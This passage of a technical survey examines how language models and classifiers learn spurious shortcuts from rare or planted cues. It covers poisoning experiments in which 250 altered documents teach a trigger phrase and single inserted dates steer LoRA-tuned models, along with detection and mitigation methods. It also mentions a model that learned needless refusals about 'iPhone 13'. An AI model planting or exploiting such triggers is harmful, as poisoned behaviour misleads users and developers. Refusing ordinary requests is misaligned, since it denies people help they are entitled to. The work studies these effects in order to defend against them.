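The bag-of-words classifier helps explain this, because reviews that don't mention Nolan don't change the weight of his name. In one pass through the data, five Nolan reviews therefore change that weight by about the same amount whether the dataset has 10,000 reviews or a million, unless the classifier learns from the extra reviews to predict the five labels from other words. That could not happen with the altered documents, because ordinary text contains no other clue that gibberish is about to follow.

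Some results suggest that the number of training steps containing the cue matters more than the number of examples. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with different concentrations of altered text. The number of altered examples again mattered most, but the model needed more of them when many fell into the same batch. This fits the earlier calculation for Adam, in which an isolated appearance of a word moves its weight by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size, so ten examples in one batch may have little more effect than one.

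The link gradually weakened when training continued on ordinary text alone, even though such text would hardly ever contain the phrase. An association can therefore fade without counterexamples, probably because the training changed weights that the phrase shares with other text.

These findings make it more plausible that a small number of texts in a huge dataset can teach a shortcut, as a few refusals may have done with "iPhone 13" in Tülu 3. They don't support the claim that rare cues have an advantage over frequent ones. Adding other training data barely weakened the cue's effect, but a higher count still helped, since 250 documents were enough to teach the shortcut and 100 were not. The phrase also didn't dominate what the models learned, because it changed their behaviour only when it was present.

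### One date per text

A cue can also make up only a tiny part of each text and still appear in thousands of texts. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *LoRA Users Beware* by inserting dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class. They used LoRA to fine-tune models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of film reviews, financial texts, commonsense questions and short biographies. They inserted one item into each altered text in the "light" condition, and enough items to equal 10% of the text's original length in tokens in the "aggressive" condition.

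One date per text was enough to control predictions. A model trained on unaltered data assigned 10,997 of 25,000 test texts to class 1. A model trained with a date in the class 1 texts assigned 24,488 (98%) to class 1 when a date was added to every test text. A date linked to class 0 shifted predictions toward class 0 just as strongly.

Mateos Salles and colleagues call this a single token, but most tokenisers split a date such as 2014-09-25 into several. More importantly, the cue was not rare in the training set. The test set is the same size as the one in the film review dataset, which has 12,500 training reviews per class. If every review in one class contained a date, the cue was as common as RegText's inserted words.

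How much a model relies on a cue also depends on whether some examples of the class lack it. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a Brown University honours thesis that continues this work, includes an experiment on the image-processing part of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Mateos Salles added a patch to images of one of the ten CIFAR10 classes and fine-tuned the model with LoRA. When 75% of that class's training images had the patch, accuracy at rank 1 was only 0.3 percentage points higher on test data with patches than on clean test data. When all of them had it, the difference was 10 points.

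Since each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a 10-point difference suggests that the model no longer recognised the class without its patch. The unpatched quarter had apparently been enough to keep the model using the genuine features. This fits the argument that a shortcut reduces the gradient on other features only in the examples that contain it.

### What LoRA rank changes

The rank of LoRA's added matrices limits how many independent changes fine-tuning can make to each of the model's weight matrices. Mateos Salles and colleagues compared ranks from 1 to 64 and measured reliance on the cue as accuracy on test texts with the cue minus accuracy on clean texts.

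The table gives the thesis's measurements of this gap, in percentage points, for a model with 335 million parameters trained on film reviews. Half of the training texts in the affected class contained the cue.

| Inserted item | Amount per review | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | One | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names | One | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
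| HTML tags | One | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates | 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Country names | 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags | 10% of length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

With heavy corruption, the gap shrinks as the rank rises. With light corruption, it grows for country names and HTML tags but shrinks slightly for dates. In the original version of the paper, also titled *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) claimed that reliance under light corruption was "proportional to the LoRA rank". When the item came at the start of the text, their gap rose from 4.1 points at rank 1 to 11.3 at rank 64. In the equivalent results in the thesis, it falls from 4.14 to 3.80.

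The thesis still concludes that higher ranks generally increase reliance on a light cue, with dates as an exception for this model. On this evidence, the effect of rank under light corruption depends on the cue and perhaps on the model. Both versions find that one item per text can control predictions.

The conclusion about heavy corruption also has many exceptions. Across all four datasets, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. It fell for all six models on film reviews but rose for three of the four models tested on biographies.

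The gap is also a poor measure of reliance. A date cannot correct a prediction that is already right, so a model that makes few errors on clean texts must have a small gap, even if it would follow the date over everything else in the review. The model whose predictions changed almost completely when dates were added had a rank of 64. Higher-rank models may have been better at judging sentiment.

The results for longer training support this explanation. For the smallest model on heavily corrupted film reviews, the gap after 500 steps was 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3 points, so most of the difference between ranks had disappeared. This suggests the rank 1 model had mainly been slower to learn the task.

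Mateos Salles argues instead that a cue needs only one direction of change in the weights, which rank 1 already provides, while the intended task needs several. In his account, when the cue is light, training does little to push the model to use the additional directions for the task. When the cue is heavy, the model learns it so quickly that its gradient fades, and the additional directions can then be used for genuine features. But in both conditions, half of the texts in the affected class contain no cue, so the model needs genuine features to classify them. It is unclear why a single date would remove that need when many dates do not.

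Full fine-tuning also produces the effect. When Mateos Salles fine-tuned all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on corrupted film reviews, the gap was 6.2 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points for the same model with LoRA and heavy corruption. For three of the other four models, however, full fine-tuning gave a smaller gap than LoRA at rank 1.

### Distinctive or rare?

A planted cue is usually both rare in the original data and distinctive, meaning that it seldom occurs with the other label after planting. These two properties are easy to confuse. Rare words tend to be distinctive, but not always, and frequent words can be distinctive too.

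Suppose someone inserts a word into 250 positive reviews that do not already contain it, in the invented dataset of 10,000 reviews. The table gives the initial push on the word's weight and its final weight in a bag-of-words classifier that uses only that word.

| Word before insertion | Positive / negative reviews afterwards | Initial push | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | 250 / 0 | 125 | no limit |
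| A word in five negative reviews | 250 / 5 | 122.5 | 3.9 |
| A word in 400 positive reviews | 650 / 0 | 325 | no limit |
| "Movie" | 3,310 / 2,940 | 185 | 0.12 |

The insertions add 125 to the initial push in every case. "Movie" ends with a tiny weight because 2,940 negative reviews contradict the association. The word that was already in 400 positive reviews is far more frequent than the made-up word, but its initial push is larger and its weight has no limit. In this classifier, a word's prior frequency weakens a planted cue only if some of the word's earlier uses are counterexamples.

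The experiments are consistent with this, although none was designed to test it. Film reviews often mention countries, and the IMDB reviews contain many HTML line breaks, but dates written as 2014-09-25 are unusual in them. With one item per review at rank 1, dates had a gap of 4.21 points, compared with 0.67 for country names and 0.74 for HTML tags. The difference could be due to dates having fewer counterexamples or to their length in tokens.

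Mateos Salles also varied how many different dates he inserted, from a single repeated date to a new one drawn each time, and the effect persisted throughout. With many different dates, each one is rare, but the date format is still common among the altered reviews. He concludes that the model learned about dates as a whole. A rare date then influences the prediction because of what the model learned from other dates, much as "Nolan" could acquire a weight from reviews of other directors' films.

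The NICO++ experiment separates familiarity from distinctiveness more clearly. The network had probably seen autumn scenes and water often in pretraining. Yang and colleagues made them distinctive by removing all other training photographs with the same setting. A familiar feature could therefore become a shortcut from ten examples. They did not test an unfamiliar feature in the same way, so the result does not show whether unfamiliarity would have strengthened the effect.

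A comparison for language models would need to vary three things independently: how common the word is in pretraining, how many fine-tuning texts contain it, and how many of those texts have the opposite label from the rest. Researchers could choose several common words and several rare ones, all unrelated to the task and equal in length in tokens. They could remove every fine-tuning text that already contains any of these words, then insert each word into 10, 100 or 1,000 of the remaining texts, with 0%, 10% or 40% of the insertions in the opposite class. Each fine-tuned model would then classify new texts with and without the word, including texts whose correct label differs from the one the word usually appeared with in training.

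If rarity in pretraining matters in itself, obscure words should change more predictions than everyday words with the same count and purity. If rarity in the fine-tuning set helps, words that appear in 10 texts should change more predictions than equally pure words that appear in 1,000. If distinctiveness matters instead, the effect should shrink as the share of counterexamples rises, and it should be similar for everyday and obscure words.

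## Finding and weakening word-level shortcuts

The researchers described in the last section planted the cues themselves, so they knew which ones to test. In ordinary training data, someone first has to find the shortcuts among tens of thousands of words. One approach examines what a trained model relies on, and another counts how often words and labels occur together. To weaken these shortcuts, developers can then change the data or the training. Most of these methods work better for frequent words than for rare ones.

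### Searching a trained model

Wang and colleagues, who studied the review that calls Spielberg a great storyteller, search for shortcuts in three steps:

1. Find influential words. BERT bases its prediction on a special marker at the start of each text, and its attention scores indicate how much each word contributes to that marker. For each occurrence of a word, they multiply this score by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if the prediction is negative. They then average over all occurrences.
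2. Compare two datasets. "Good" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews. The words whose importance differs most between the datasets become suspects.
3. Replace each suspect with near-synonyms. "Delicious" also matters in only one of the datasets, but a word with a similar meaning should lead to the same predictions. If accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably a shortcut.

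The first step also lowers the scores of rare words. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of a word's average importance and subtract λ/log(1 + c), where c is the number of occurrences. With natural logarithms and λ = 4, "Nolan" (five occurrences) would need about five times the average importance of "excellent" (400 occurrences) to get the same score. With λ = 10, it would need 50 times as much. They describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, yet the top-50 lists at these two settings share only 56% of their words.

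Three crowd workers checked the results by judging whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows the share of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts.

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen shortcuts were mostly products and brands, such as "Pyrex", which are easy to tell from words of praise. For films, two thirds of the words on the final list were not shortcuts. These figures also don't show how many shortcuts the method missed. The best evidence on that comes from biographies of surgeons and physicians, selected so that gender predicted occupation. The top 50 words included 9 of the 12 gendered words that researchers had listed in advance, but words such as "she" and "his" are very frequent,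 so the result may not hold for rare words.

Masking the confirmed shortcuts in the training data and retraining raised accuracy on other kinds of review by at most 1.4 percentage points, and lowered it slightly in one of six tests. In the biographies, masking reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

### Detection by counts

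The z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues uses only word counts, so it needs no trained model and can rank a whole vocabulary in seconds. But it gives "excellent" and a spurious word with the same counts the same score, and it doesn't measure whether a model uses either. Its significance test also excludes most rare words, as it did in SNLI. With two balanced labels and 30,000 distinct words, even a word that appears with only one label needs about 25 occurrences to reach significance at a 1% error rate with the Bonferroni correction.

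The model-based method is also unreliable for rare words. If only five reviews contain a word, a single changed prediction moves the accuracy on them by 20 points. However, a developer could create more occurrences by inserting "Nolan" into a thousand reviews that don't mention him, then count how many of the trained model's predictions change. This would measure the model's reliance on the name however rarely it occurred in training. Testing 20,000 rare words this way would take 20 million predictions, which is feasible for a small classifier but requires a lot of compute for a large model.

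Another option is to pool results across many words. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith take the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and compare a model's accuracy on test texts where a word appears with its usual label and on texts where it appears with a different one. If the model has not learned the associations, the two accuracies should be about equal. They used fairly frequent words, but the same test could pool all the words that occurred exactly five times in training, each always with the same label. A clear difference in accuracy would show that the model relies on such words as a group, even if no single word provides enough evidence.

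### Giving suspect examples less weight

A developer with a list of suspicious words can give the texts that contain them less weight in training. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed LTGR, do this in *Less Learn Shortcut*. They call a word biased if it occurs in at least three training texts and at least 80% of those texts have the same label.

They mainly used a Chinese dataset of 238,766 question pairs, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same. Of the distinct words in the dataset, 27% are biased, and 41% of the pairs contain at least one biased word. The word for "float", for example, occurs in five pairs, none of which match. The threshold is so low that a word unrelated to the label has a 41% chance of counting as biased if it occurs in five pairs. Chance can't explain most of the biased words, though. Because 58% of the pairs match,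 chance would mainly produce words that go with matching pairs, but 70% of the biased words go with pairs that don't match.

A biased word with purity d and f occurrences gets the score

b = d + αf,

where α sets the importance of frequency. A text's score is the average over its biased words. In tasks with pairs of sentences, word overlap can point to a different label from the biased words, and the text then gets the lowest of its words' scores instead. The loss on the text is multiplied by

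1 − β(b − b_min)/(b_max − b_min),

where b is now the text's score, b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest scores of any text with a biased word, and β sets the largest reduction. All other texts keep a weight of 1.

The frequency term can work against the method's purpose. In the invented film reviews, suppose β is 0.5 and a review contains one biased word. If scores depend only on purity and range from 0.8 to 1, a review with "Nolan" gets a weight of 0.5 and one with "excellent" gets 0.88. If frequency also counts, with α at 0.001 and scores ranging from 0.8 to 1.4, the "Nolan" review gets 0.83 and the "excellent" review gets 0.63. The method then discounts the genuine word, "excellent", more than the spurious one because "excellent" is more common.

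Reweighting also leaves a word's purity unchanged if every text containing it has the same label. In the bag-of-words classifier, the weight of "Nolan" would still grow without limit, but more slowly.

Du and colleagues tested the method on BERT, RoBERTa and the similar Chinese model ERNIE. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points on question pairs designed to be difficult and by 0.5 to 0.9 points on ordinary test pairs. After training on SNLI, accuracy on HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap, rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points. After training on MultiNLI, where only 0.25% of the training texts contain a biased word, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose only from 52.0% to 52.2%. Du and colleagues credit the frequency term with part of the gains, but adding it to purity helped in only five of nine comparisons on difficult test sets.

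### What a few counterexamples can do

A more direct remedy is to add or keep texts that contradict the shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a few hundred such texts can make a large difference. They studied word overlap, which usually goes with entailment in MultiNLI. Of about 393,000 training examples, only 727 are non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

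BERT scored 62.5% on HANS after fine-tuning on this data, while the same network without pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance. A larger version of RoBERTa reached 77.1%. Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment examples from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models also scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not hurt performance. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions in the training data.

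In QQP, a dataset of about 364,000 question pairs from the website Quora, questions that use the same words usually mean the same thing. The test set PAWS contains exceptions, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" paired with a version that swaps "smart" and "dumb". Adding inference datasets to BERT's QQP training raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%, still below chance. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs.

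The models also needed time to learn the exceptions. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This fits the earlier argument about gradients from exceptions. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned the exceptions.

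Word overlap is a very common feature, so these results don't show how many counterexamples a rare word needs. In the one-word classifier, a rare word needs very few. Without counterexamples, the weight of "Nolan" grows without limit. A single negative review of a Nolan film makes it settle at ln 5, or about 1.6, and a second lowers that to 0.9. A word that appears in 400 reviews, all with the same label, would need 80 counterexamples to get down to 1.6. But a dataset may contain hundreds of words like "Nolan", and someone has to find or write a counterexample for each.

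### The limits of balancing

Balancing every word so that it occurs equally often with each label still leaves correlations between word pairs and labels, as Schwartz and Stanovsky showed with "very good" and "not bad". They also describe an arms race in which researchers filter out the examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense built this way, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They say such datasets typically stay difficult for a year or two.

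They also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should learn this association even though some gifts disappoint. They recommend keeping such associations, training on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer. One of their examples is "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence.

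Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of words at once by weighting the training examples so that each word's occurrences were spread as evenly as possible across the labels. The table shows the average distance from balance before and after weighting, where 0 is perfect balance. QNLI is a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
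|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The procedure made single words more balanced but pairs of neighbouring words less balanced. This may be because balancing a word can require giving a few examples very large weights. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. For an even split over the three labels, those 13 would need on average 364 times the weight of the contradictions, and any word pairs in them would then look strongly predictive. On MultiNLI, which was nearly balanced to begin with, the procedure made even single words less balanced.

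RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still did significantly better on texts with a word's usual label. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned the old associations through word pairs, but they didn't test this directly. They also point out that examples with an unusual label may be of lower quality, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

The procedure could not have helped with rare words, because it covered only words that occurred at least 100 times. Each word also had to appear at least once with every label, since no choice of weights can balance a word that appears with only one.

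### Keeping words close to their pretrained meaning

Instead of changing the data, developers can limit what fine-tuning does to the model. Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves spurious words towards genuine ones, as with "spielberg" and "exquisite". To measure this, they list a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. A reference classifier trained on unbiased data then gives each neighbour a probability of being positive. The word's spurious score is the average absolute difference between neighbours of the same rank:

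(1/K) Σᵢ |f(nᵢ) − f(nᵢ′)|

Here K is 100, f is the reference classifier, and nᵢ and nᵢ′ are the i-th neighbours before and after fine-tuning. On a scale of 0 to 100, "movie" scored 67.4 when every training review containing it was negative, and 0.09 when the training reviews were unbiased. "Film", which the researchers had not linked to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

Their remedies, called NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), limit this movement in four ways. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy first on test data with the same bias as the training data and then, after the slash, on unbiased texts that contain a planted word. In the second dataset, a set of online comments, every training comment with the word "people" was toxic.

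| Training | Amazon reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 / 53.3 | 86.5 / 50.3 |
| NFL-F: freeze the language model and train only the classifier on top | 89.5 / 77.3 | 75.3 / 70.3 |
| NFL-CO: penalise changes in each word's representation | 92.9 / 85.7 | 78.9 / 73.4 |
| NFL-CP: penalise changes in the model's weights | 95.3 / 91.3 | 84.8 / 80.9 |
| NFL-PT: freeze the language model, then train added input vectors and the classifier | 94.2 / 92.9 | 82.5 / 78.2 |
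| Standard fine-tuning, then retrain the classifier on unbiased data | 93.4 / 88.9 | 85.9 / 78.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning on unbiased data only | 94.8 / 95.6 | 85.2 / 82.2 |

NFL-CP and NFL-PT performed nearly as well as training on unbiased data, without using any. They also did better than retraining only the classifier, which assumes that the model has learned the genuine features but weights them badly. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this assumption tenuous. In their XOR task, the intended feature stays suppressed, so a retrained classifier would have little to recover.

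Freezing a model's weights doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts. LoRA also freezes them, yet a single date in each text could still control the tuned model's predictions. Chew and colleagues planted only frequent words, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well NFL works for a word that occurs just five times.

The spurious score can also detect shortcuts, even for rare words, because its only input is the word. Human judges confirmed 53% of its top 50 words for film reviews as spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. Chew and colleagues had no unbiased reference classifier for this test, so they used the fine-tuned model itself. The words confirmed in the toxicity data included "witches" and "pitches", each one letter away from a common insult. Their scores may reflect this similar spelling more than anything the model learned from texts containing them. The judges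 also accepted "not" as spurious in film reviews, although it is necessary for classifying sentiment.

### The cost of suppressing rare words

Minimum counts, priors and weight penalties all keep a model from giving much weight to a word based on only five reviews, even when the word does express sentiment. Suppose "sublime" also occurs in five of the invented reviews, all positive. Its counts are identical to those of "Nolan", so a method that uses only counts must give both words the same weight.

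Of two new reviews, "An overlong Nolan film" is negative and "sublime, if overlong" is positive. "Overlong" has an assumed weight of −0.8, and the other weights come from one-word classifiers. The penalty on squared weights is the same as before, and the prior adds ten imaginary reviews of each label for every word.

| Treatment | Weight of "Nolan" and "sublime" | Weight of "excellent" | "An overlong Nolan film" | "Sublime, if overlong" |
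|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 100,000 steps | 3.85 | 1.73 | wrong | right |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1.18 | 1.70 | wrong | right |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 0.59 | 1.64 | right | wrong |
| Prior | 0.41 | 1.61 | right | wrong |
| Minimum count of ten | 0 | 1.73 | right | wrong |

No treatment gets both reviews right. The treatments hardly affect the common word "excellent", so a developer who checks only common words would not notice these errors.

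The best compromise depends on how many rare words are genuine. In the earlier example, 700 words were pure in five reviews each, about 500 of them by chance and 200 because of their meaning. When one of these words appears in a new review, the review's label matches the word's earlier label every time if the word is genuine and half the time if it isn't, or about 64% of the time overall. The best weight is therefore 0.59, which a penalty of λ = 3 happens to produce. If there were 2,000 genuine words instead of 200, the labels would match 90% of the time and the best weight would be 2.2. Developers can estimate the proportion of genuine words by comparing the number of pure words with the number expected by chance, but they can't tell from this which words are genuine.

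Telling "sublime" from "Nolan" requires information from outside the dataset. Restaurant reviews could help, since "sublime" should indicate praise there too. A developer could also replace all names with a placeholder, which removes "Nolan" however rare the name is but loses comparisons such as "on par with *Titanic*". Pretraining may be the most useful source. A pretrained model probably represents "sublime" as similar to "superb", so it can learn how to treat "sublime" from reviews that use more common words of praise. Methods such as NFL-CP look the most promising for rare words because they preserve that similarity, whereas a minimum count discards the word. However, they wouldn't stop "Nolan" from gaining weight through other directors whose films get good reviews.

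### From BERT to current models

The experiments in this section used models released between 2018 and 2021, which are far smaller than current chat models and were trained to choose from a short list of labels. Researchers have since applied some of the ideas to newer models. SURF and TURF search for shortcuts in chat models. The harmless requests in DeShortcut-Align and the true premises added to Tülu 3's training data serve as counterexamples. A newer remedy is to name the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning.

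Less-Learn-Shortcut, balancing by word counts and NFL still lack comparable results on models of this generation. The first two would also be harder to apply to chat models, which are trained on written answers instead of labels. A developer would first have to choose a behaviour to count, such as refusing. For "iPhone 13" in Tülu 3, the developer would find a handful of refusals, and the obvious remedy would be to add a few helpful answers about the phone. Murray and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how many answers would be enough.
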